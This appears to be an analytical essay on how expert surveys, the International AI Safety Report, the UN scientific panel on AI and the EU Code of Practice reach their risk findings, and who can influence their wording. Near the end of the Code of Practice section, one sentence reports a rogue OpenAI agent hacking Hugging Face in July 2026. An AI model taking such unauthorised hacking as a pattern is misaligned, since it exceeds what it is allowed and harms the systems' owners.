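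For responsibility and vulnerability, the study did define consensus. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to be exactly on it (an appendix says more than 50 percent). Among the vulnerability ratings, 81 percent of those with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Part of this difference may come from the consensus rule. A median of 5 requires about half the experts or more to choose 5, so such a rating already nearly meets the second condition, while a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chose 3.

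Experts can have a stake in the severity estimates too, because the estimates could affect regulation. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call 10 percent a descriptive reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could push some risks across it. But they also write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory measures. An expert who knows this and wants regulation has a reason to answer 11 instead of 9. In an average of 120 answers, one person who raises an estimate from 40 to 90 adds less than half a point, but a dozen people doing the same would add 5 points.

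The presentation also mixes findings with recommendations. A summary on the study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that experts "point to three implications", including that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. The panel did not vote on this. According to the paper, the survey didn't ask which measures would work or anyone should adopt, so the research team must have inferred the implications from the ratings. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors and presumably had no strong objection. Negotiators would call that consensus, but readers could easily mistake it for a survey finding.

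Peter Slattery, one of the core authors, gave Burnham a more modest reading of the results in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He said experts thought these risks were "worth paying attention to now", not that they would definitely happen. The study supports that reading well but gives much weaker support for the exact probabilities, partly because experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than others, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

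### Forecasts that somebody scores

A panellist who gives a careless answer in a Delphi survey usually faces no penalty. Forecasting tournaments try to change this by scoring predictions against what happens. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the lowest score wins. An expert who believes the chance is 20 percent can expect a score of 0.16 for saying so and a worse score, 0.65, for exaggerating it to 90 percent.

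However, scoring protects against wild exaggeration much better than against small shifts towards the group. If an expert who believes the probability is 20 percent reports the group's 10 percent instead, their expected score worsens only from 0.16 to 0.17. A difference that small will be undetectable unless there are a great many questions.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters made predictions and had a chance to persuade one another. They included domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups barely converged on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues note that in long-range forecasting, domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. This is one reason to suspect that their own panel's figures are too high. But superforecasters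 built their record on questions that resolved within a few years at most, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to unprecedented events.

The Delphi figures are difficult to check against such tournaments. For catastrophes by 2030, Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but those estimates used a threshold of 800 million deaths, while their own survey used one million. They also say their panel's judgements broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but this is a loose standard, since 2.2 percent is within a factor of ten of 21.5 percent.

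The Forecasting Research Institute has also run an expert panel on AI since 2025. Going back to a panel as events unfold can show whether experts changed their answers before or after the evidence came in, which neither a single Delphi study nor a forecast for the end of the century can show.

### Is persistent disagreement a failure?

Lasting disagreement on a panel is a problem for an organiser who promised a single number, but it may be the most useful result for a minister. A risk that every expert puts at about 20 percent calls for different preparations, and probably different research, from one that most experts put at 8 percent and a minority at 75.

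Disagreement that survives several rounds of feedback shows that not everyone has conformed to the group, but the experts may still not have formed their views independently. If 60 panellists take their view from one influential essay and 60 from another, the panel will look deeply divided but contain only about two independent opinions. People may also keep an estimate because they have defended it in public for years, and anonymity within a survey does little to prevent this.

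The topics on which panellists still disagree are a more telling sign. If panellists are responding to evidence, they should end up closer together on risks with a track record than on unprecedented ones. That gap should be smaller if they are mainly following the group. Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical frequencies, than about areas with precedents, such as cybercrime.

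The published intervals fit this only in part. By the calculation used above, the standard deviation is about 20 points for false information, which people can already observe, and 27 to 29 for dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. But it is also about 29 for weapons and cyberattacks, a category that combines everyday cybercrime with biological weapons. The average for false information is also lower, which leaves less room for answers to spread. And the experts may have been closer together on familiar risks from the start, in which case the feedback did not cause the narrower spread. Comparing the first and last rounds could settle this. If evidence caused the convergence, the spread should have shrunk most for the risks with the most evidence.

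## Who can change the text of the international AI risk reports?

A Delphi panel can report a median, but the two international reports on AI risk are written in prose, so someone has to choose the words. A government can veto a sentence in an IPCC summary, but not in either of these reports. Governments, companies and the institutions that host the work can still influence the text by helping to pick the authors or topics, commenting on drafts, paying for the work, or refusing to support the result.

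| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | The chair, whom the UK government commissioned | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who comments? | Governments' nominees, senior researchers, companies, civil society groups | Outside experts, if the panel consults them; governments, in meetings with the co-chairs |
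| Who decides the wording? | The chair and the writers | The 40 members |
| How does disagreement appear? | In the text; governments' nominees may add a dissenting note | In a general disclaimer and a list of evidence gaps |
| What is public about the drafting? | The procedures and the contributors' names | The number of meetings, and the names of members, staff and donors |

### The chair and the governments' nominees

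The UK government hosted the Bletchley Park summit and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. Each country that attended the summit nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during work on each report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, meaning that nobody sustains an objection. If they fail, the chair decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their view.

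An objection that could remove a sentence from an IPCC summary can therefore lead to at most a footnote in the AI report, showing readers that somebody disagreed. Oddly, the procedures give only the governments' nominees the right to such a footnote. The report must acknowledge disagreement in the wider expert community, but a writer who loses an argument with the chair has no stated right to publish a dissent.

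The UK wrote these procedures for the first report and called for a review before any later one. The UK government (2025) says the January 2025 edition followed them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement slightly differently in the 2026 edition: the writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership, and the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". No government would have the final say, but it isn't clear who would prevail if most of the writers disagreed with the chair.

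Many of the people who give this technical feedback are officials. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 lists 31 nominees, more than half of whom worked for a ministry, a public agency or an intergovernmental body. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States a lawyer from its Department of Commerce. An official who worries about press coverage at home can ask for another caveat or a newer source, and the request will look technical. The writers can refuse such a request, but they should accept it if it is a good one, whatever the official's motive.

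The secretariat collates the nominees' comments, passes them to the writers and coordinates the edits that follow. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The other five came from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Whoever condenses comments from some 30 countries decides which points stand out, as did whoever summarised the panellists' comments in the Delphi study on AI risks. The UK government therefore has access to the drafting that no other government has, though there is no sign that the British staff have abused it. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find it a long-term international home.

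Companies and civil society groups also review drafts. The 2026 edition lists 18 reviewing organisations from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 30 from civil society. The categories are rough, since NASSCOM, the trade association of the Indian software industry, appears under civil society. So do at least five organisations that employed one of the report's writers. None of the writers lists an AI developer as an affiliation.

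AI developers are valuable reviewers because they know things nobody else does, such as the results of unpublished safety tests. This knowledge may also make it hard for the writers to contradict them. Bengio and colleagues say only that the team considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate". Without the comments and replies, outsiders can't work out how often OpenAI or Meta got the changes it asked for. Crippa and Bayer were able to do this for governments at the IPCC.

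The most visible change between the editions is that the 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In the foreword, Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts such as the UN panel. These reasons are sensible, but a company fighting copyright lawsuits or a government that wants more data centres would also have had reasons to like the change. Bengio mentions "extensive consultation" without saying who asked for what. As with an IPCC outline, the writers cannot rely on the underlying evidence to resist a request to drop a topic.

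### Two passages on disagreement

An interim version of the first edition appeared in May 2024. It addressed researchers' differing views on the risks partly by explaining why they differed. According to a summary by techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, the researchers had different expectations about what society will do to reduce the risks and how well those measures will work.

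An explanation like this is useful to a minister. Suppose two experts agree about the technology, but one puts the chance of some AI-enabled disaster at 5 percent and the other at 40, only because the first expects governments to require safety tests and the second doesn't. The minister's own decision helps determine which figure applies, and an average of 22.5 percent wouldn't describe either future.

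In the 2026 edition's executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths for AI development by 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They explain what could cause the slowdown or the acceleration, so a reader knows what to watch for, but the passage doesn't give probabilities or identify who expects which outcome.

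A researcher who puts the chance of acceleration at 5 percent could sign this passage, and so could one who puts it at 60 percent. The same is true of "the risk cannot be excluded". The writers may have chosen such broad wording because they didn't know the answer, not because they were bargaining, and in that case a sentence that covers every possibility is honest. Bengio seems to have seen the problem, because the foreword says the edition draws on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

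### What the United States withheld

A July 2025 notice included a United States nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 edition, published the following February, lists the same countries and organisations except the United States. Bengio said that the Americans had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not explain why. The United States may have disliked the content, or it may have been pulling back from international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

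Signing would not have committed the United States to any finding, because the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it. The United States withheld its name and its nominee's help in promoting the findings at home, which the UK notice lists as one of the panel members' tasks. American researchers still helped write the report, and American companies still reviewed it.

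The refusal also didn't stop publication, because the Safety Report, unlike the summary that governments failed to approve in Nairobi, doesn't need their agreement.

The drafting before the refusal is harder to assess. A government can comment on drafts, win some changes and then decline to be associated with the result. Its support is also useful to the organisers. Bengio has said that the wider the international consensus on AI, the better, and AAP's press release for the 2026 edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes the report as "backed by" its Expert Advisory Panel. A chair who wants backing has a reason to accommodate a nominee who might withhold it, even if the nominee has no veto. If the United States wanted changes in return for its support, the writers evidently didn't make all of them, but it may have intended to withdraw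 regardless of what the report contained.

### How governments negotiated themselves out of the UN panel's drafting

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Governments negotiated the resolution for more than half a year, and much of the argument was about their own role. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel for giving administrative guidance. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

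The developing countries reasonably worried that a panel chosen purely for technical distinction, with no government involved, could easily consist of people from the places that already dominate the field, since a few companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models. The rich countries had a different worry, one that recurs throughout the history of the IPCC.

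The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists five versions of the text between March and July 2025, so anyone can follow how it changed. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and wrote the first version, known as the zero draft. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* that under this draft the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the panel's reports, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to them.

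An outside proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have let an advisory council of 40 states revise the report's language, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment, to encourage political buy-in. Changing a sentence would take 27 votes, so 14 states could block any change. This is much safer than requiring unanimity, but votes would still decide how the report described the evidence, and 27 governments could vote for the same error because it suited them.

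The revision of 15 May instead merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a new body under the General Assembly. CADE reports that this plenary would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input. It would also have elected half of the 20 people who were to appoint the panel's members.

Three weeks later, the second revision removed both the plenary and the appointment committee. According to CADE, the Secretary-General would instead hold an open call and recommend 40 names to the General Assembly. The United Nations draft now listed independence among the panel's principles. It also provided for "due consideration" of candidates nominated by member states, and encouraged but did not require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. By the fourth revision, which the United Nations released on 17 July, disclosure was compulsory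 and the reference to member states' nominations had been removed.

Chan Valverde (2025), who led the talks with a Spanish colleague, put that version under a silence procedure, in which the text would stand unless someone objected before 1 p.m. the next day. Someone presumably objected, because the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August includes the nominations again.

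This looks like a trade in which the developing countries gave up their plenary and kept some influence over the selection, but the drafts don't show who conceded what to whom. Either way, it was legitimate bargaining, because evidence can't settle how much say a government ought to have over a scientific panel.

Some of the bargains affect what the panel can write. The third revision added an explicit statement that the resolution covers only non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's first report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. The panel explains why, so a careful reader will not take the omissions as a sign that these risks are low.

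Some changes to the draft had less effect than their wording suggests. The early draft said that three UN bodies would supply the secretariat, namely the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The second revision deleted the names, and Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the other two bodies.

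The largest effect may come from the lack of detailed principles in the resolution on the UN panel. Oweke says governments could not agree on them and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making, whereas the UN panel has to write its own. This gives its members freedom, but leaves outsiders with no rule to hold them to.

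### Forty members and one vote

The open call ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people. Many different lists of 40 would have met the criteria of expertise, discipline, geography and gender, so whoever drew up the list had wide discretion. As in the five-member panel example, the choice of members can change the result even if everyone reports their beliefs honestly.

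The General Assembly voted on the list of proposed AI panel members on 12 February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Two Americans joined the panel despite their government's opposition.

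Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could not vote against that expert alone because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, which also prevented governments from trading candidates there. If any governments lobbied for or against particular people, they did so earlier, while the Secretary-General was choosing, and that stage left no comparable public record.

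In the speeches, the UK asked the new panel's members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. China asked them to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI) as a "core issue".

The panel's first report has a good deal about capacity, but the panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure by early December 2026. So China seems to have got more of what it asked for than the UK did. This is poor evidence of Chinese influence, because a panel with so many members from developing countries would probably have written about capacity without prompting.

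### What "broad consensus" covers

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments were to discuss it. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

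In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous". They don't define the consensus, but since they wrote one text together, it is probably closer to a negotiated consensus than to a count of separate judgements.

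The disclaimer is fair to the members, who could hardly agree on everything, but readers can't learn from it how many members reject any particular claim. Suppose the report makes 100 claims and each of the 40 members rejects five, for 200 rejections in all. These could be spread evenly, so that each claim has the support of 38 members, or they could fall on just ten claims, each rejected by half the panel. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, so a minister relying on a claim couldn't tell from it whether nearly all the panel supports that claim or only half.

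The panel defines "balanced", a word often used to hide a bargain, as "evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This is a good definition for an assessment because it doesn't require equal space for benefits and risks, or for the countries that care about each. A balanced report could therefore be alarming if the evidence was. But members who disagree about AI will also disagree about which bias is undue.

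The report has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and it does this best in a list of seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. On productivity, for instance, the panel explains that forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. Like the passage in the Safety Report's interim edition, this shows readers the source of the dispute. But the dispute is in the literature, and the list doesn't show where the 40 members themselves disagreed.

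The panel wrote collectively that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the press release, co-chair Maria Ressa, speaking personally, said that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species were "too high". At least one author, then, would have accepted a stronger text. The difference between the two statements doesn't show whether other members persuaded the panel to adopt milder wording with good arguments or merely refused to sign anything else.

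Governments could comment shortly before publication. The resolution provides for the co-chairs to update the General Assembly up to twice a year and "hear views". UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records an informal briefing of the Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before the release. A public session with a transcript, even an automatically generated one, is a better place for such views than a private call, but only the members know whether they changed anything afterwards.

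The panel's stated next steps give governments more ways to influence its work. It plans short briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether governance measures work. It will also "take into account" the outcomes of the Global Dialogue, and it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Letting governments ask questions does no harm, and it helps the panel produce assessments that people can use. The commitment to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account is more worrying, because it could mean using a political discussion to adjust findings as well as to choose topics.

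Governments also control whether the panel continues. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at a review during the session that begins in 2027, the year the comprehensive report is due. Members whose mandate is up for renewal may soften the wording without being asked, to avoid annoying certain governments.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

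A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They stress that they have no evidence of capture, but they object that a reader cannot rule it out.

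Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports as they filter IPCC summaries. The panel has a fairly good answer. The UN stated in an FAQ, published before the criticism, that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the panel claims full discretion over the content in the report itself. Members have also promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they question whether the panel sets its own agenda, since governments fixed its mandate and calendar.

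Their point about money and interests is stronger. The panel names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, as its donors, but it doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. Spain also led the negotiations and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. Members had to declare their interests to be nominated, but the panel has not published the individual declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them, so the panel had precedents for both approaches.

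The declarations would help readers assess passages such as a box on open-source AI that praises the field and names models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Sber and Yandex, among others. Some panel members work for technology companies, and readers should be able to see whether their employers are on the list, even though it may well be an innocent attempt to mention every region.

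Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They slightly overstate the case by quoting the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member is *expected* to, and many still might. The objection still holds, because the panel had a mandate to document disagreements and readers can't identify any from the disclaimer.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing on the report's priorities. They argue that it emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and covers inequality and the harms of existing systems in much less depth. But of the report's eight headline findings, one is about the concentration of AI development in a few hands, two are about the unequal distribution of AI and of influence over it, and another is about human rights. The depth of these parts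 is debatable, but the panel presented them prominently. It didn't explain how it chose and ranked its topics, though, and Tucker and colleagues are right that this leaves readers guessing.

They make a similar charge about evidence. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples is the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. This is a weak example because the estimate seems to come from METR, an evaluator rather than a developer. But the general problem is real, since only the companies can see some of the evidence, and a panel that refused to use it would know less.

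They recommend that the panel publish a method for reaching conclusions, including a threshold for consensus, publish records of its deliberations, and present competing views with the basis for each. They also recommend that governments and the UN manage conflicts of interest as well as disclose them, and separate the panel's scientific work from its donors and its secretariat. The UK had asked for almost exactly the first of these five recommendations in February.

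### Judging a text without its drafts

One sentence in the preliminary report shows how much an outsider can influence the text. The panel says AI developers, governments and scientists need to talk regularly, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting those talks. The UN would gain from such a platform. Its digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat, and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies supported the work. Oweke, who has seen these bodies from the inside, describes them as lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates.

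An innocent explanation is also possible, because the staff who helped with the drafting answered to the panel on matters of content. The passage lists about a dozen existing venues, most of them outside the UN, and says that each is partial. The panel's forty members, who come from all over the world, could easily have concluded on their own that a body with universal membership has something to offer.

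Applying the working test requires knowing who first proposed the sentence, what reasons they gave, and whether the members would have accepted the same reasons from a student. An early draft and a file of comments might be enough. The IPCC publishes both, which made the studies of its summaries possible. For the AI reports, outsiders have only the names, the rules, the finished text and a few remarks to journalists. These can show who had the opportunity and motive to change the text, but not whether anyone did.

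Oddly, the openly political part of the UN process left the better record. Anyone can see that the reference to governments' nominations appeared in the June draft, was removed in July and was restored in the resolution. Outsiders can't trace a claim about the danger of AI in the same way.

Comparing the two reports is a weak way to detect sentences that governments or companies distorted in one of them, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and a third, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to its Expert Advisory Panel in 2025. The official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat was the UN's nominee to that advisory panel. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which waiting for proof may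 mean acting too late, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for it. The idea may be sound, but its appearance in both reports is not much stronger evidence for it than its appearance in one.

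## What happens when a list of AI risks also decides what companies must do?

The international AI reports don't recommend policies, so a company loses little directly when one of them describes a risk as serious. But the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns a list of risks into work that companies have to do. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025, with about 1,000 participants. The experts had to judge which risks belonged on the list and settle what AI developers should do about them in the same text.

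### What a place on the list costs

The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, left it to the code to identify the types of "systemic risk". The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must test the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

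Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must find their own way to do so.

The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets out the work required for each identified risk. The company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model, estimates the risk and keeps monitoring it after release. The testers need a PhD, three years' relevant experience or a similar qualification, and for most risks they should get at least 20 business days for testing. Independent outsiders usually have to test the model too.

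Suppose complying costs a company €3 million per model for each listed risk. Removing a risk from the list saves the company that money whether the danger is large or small, so readers learn very little about the danger from the company's objection to listing it. A children's rights group has the opposite incentive. It would want abuse images on the list even if it doubted that they met the legal definition, because listing them makes companies act.

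### Who was in the room

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. They ran four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on risk assessment, one on technical safeguards and one on governance. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards while chairing the International AI Safety Report. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336.

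The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced dedicated workshops for model developers and member states, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on the models to additional ones. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had privileged access.

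It made sense to meet the developers separately, because they know what a test costs and whether a safeguard works, and they were unlikely to describe their security to 1,000 people. That knowledge is relevant to the duties in the code. It gives them no special authority on whether discrimination is a serious risk, but the separate meetings also gave them extra chances to argue about that.

### Four versions of the list

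Each version had a main list of risks that every signatory had to assess and a second, looser list of other risks. The table tracks the risks that the drafters moved or that critics cared most about.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main | Main | Main | Main |
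| Loss of control | Main | Main, as "loss of human oversight" | Main | Main |
| AI that automates AI research | Main | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main | Main | Second | Second |
| Child abuse images and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Second | Second | Second |
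| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Second |
| Duty towards the second list | May consider it | Must consider it | Consider it "as appropriate" | Must draw on it |

The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) with open questions, including which criteria should make a risk systemic. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, replied that the drafters were implicitly calculating probability and severity. It asked them to weigh both explicitly, based on evidence, and to broaden the entry on discrimination.

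The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024) included criteria for listing risks but no estimates of probability or severity. Some criteria concerned the harm, such as how fast it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The others were practical, namely whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a developer could assess it, and whether anyone had already done so. The practical criteria make sense for choosing duties, since a company can't run a test that nobody can design. But they count against dangers that researchers can't yet measure, however large.

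The chairs didn't specifically explain why automated AI research lost its own entry, but they wrote that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which is probably the reason and a good one.

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the largest change, moving discrimination to the second list. The chairs explained that they had focused the main list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

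Changes in wording also affected what companies would test for. In the second draft, the entry on manipulation covered "large-scale manipulation with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values", with election interference as an example. In the third, it became "the targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons, in particular through multi-turn interactions", and the distortion had to cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. With this change, a company would look at whether a chatbot could talk someone into a harmful choice rather than at propaganda campaigns. The chairs said only that they had refined and expanded the descriptions. The final version covers beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions democratic processes again.

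Critics called the second list in the third draft optional, which was slightly unfair because companies still had to select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. But the reading was natural, since the chairs themselves described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess".

The final text is stricter. Companies must list possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, abuse images and concentration of power, and then work out which are systemic. A company can still conclude that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk, but it must always treat the four main risks, which include cyberattacks, as systemic.

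### Did the changes come with evidence?

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed biased outputs and abuse images among well-established harms, and described new evidence of subtler bias. Two months later, discrimination was dropped from the main list of risks in a code that the report's chair was helping to draft. The two texts are consistent, because the report described harms and the code applied a legal definition. But no study had shown that AI models had stopped discriminating, so the change gives readers no new information about the danger.

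The legal argument had substance. Older and weaker models also discriminate, so discrimination is arguably not "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this reading is too narrow, since an explanatory passage of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with the Ada Lovelace Institute, 5Rights and others, adds that the Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of high-impact capabilities. Strictly, that determines which models the rules cover, not which risks count. Still, it would be odd to regulate a model because many people use it and then ignore the risks that come from such wide use. Some of the politicians who negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in support of the broader reading.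 More data on how often models discriminate would not settle this legal dispute.

The critics argue that other laws are not enough, and for child abuse images they have the better argument. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, point out that developers are often the only people who can inspect and clean their training data. Researchers found child abuse material in LAION-5B, a well-known dataset, only because it was open. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model can't inspect the data used to train it.

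The chairs' third reason was unrelated to how dangerous a risk is. According to the joint letter, they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that almost none of those frameworks dealt meaningfully with human rights or child abuse images. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom took part in the drafting, report that someone at a workshop for civil society in March 2025 spoke of reducing the requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovations.

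The working test gives different results for different changes. The third draft restored the name "loss of control" because commenters found it clearer, and a student could have won that change. A student could also have made the legal argument about "specific". But ease of compliance mattered partly because companies could refuse to sign, and nobody would have noticed a student's refusal. In the joint letter, signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues described the process as "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". Neither text documents a particular company obtaining a particular change.

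The tightening between March and July doesn't look like a response to new evidence either. The findings on bias that the critics cited were already public when the chairs wrote the third draft. The chairs may have found the critics' legal arguments persuasive or worried about the publicity, but the final text doesn't give a reason. If publicity was the reason, civil society groups also bargained successfully.

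Industry lobbyists complained that the code required too much. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomes several improvements but calls some provisions overly complex, inflexible and "beyond AI Act requirements". It warns that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefit. That can happen, because a safety team that spends a month on paperwork has a month less for testing. Each side had a reason to complain whatever the draft contained, so complaints from both sides don't show that the chairs got the balance right.

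In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, raised the concern that the third draft defined risks outside an established scientific consensus. If that concern was about loss of control, it is weaker now, because a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The drafting of the code is better documented than the drafting of either international AI report. Anyone can compare the drafts and read the chairs' reasons for many of the changes. But the chairs often attribute changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholder.

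### Signatures and enforcement

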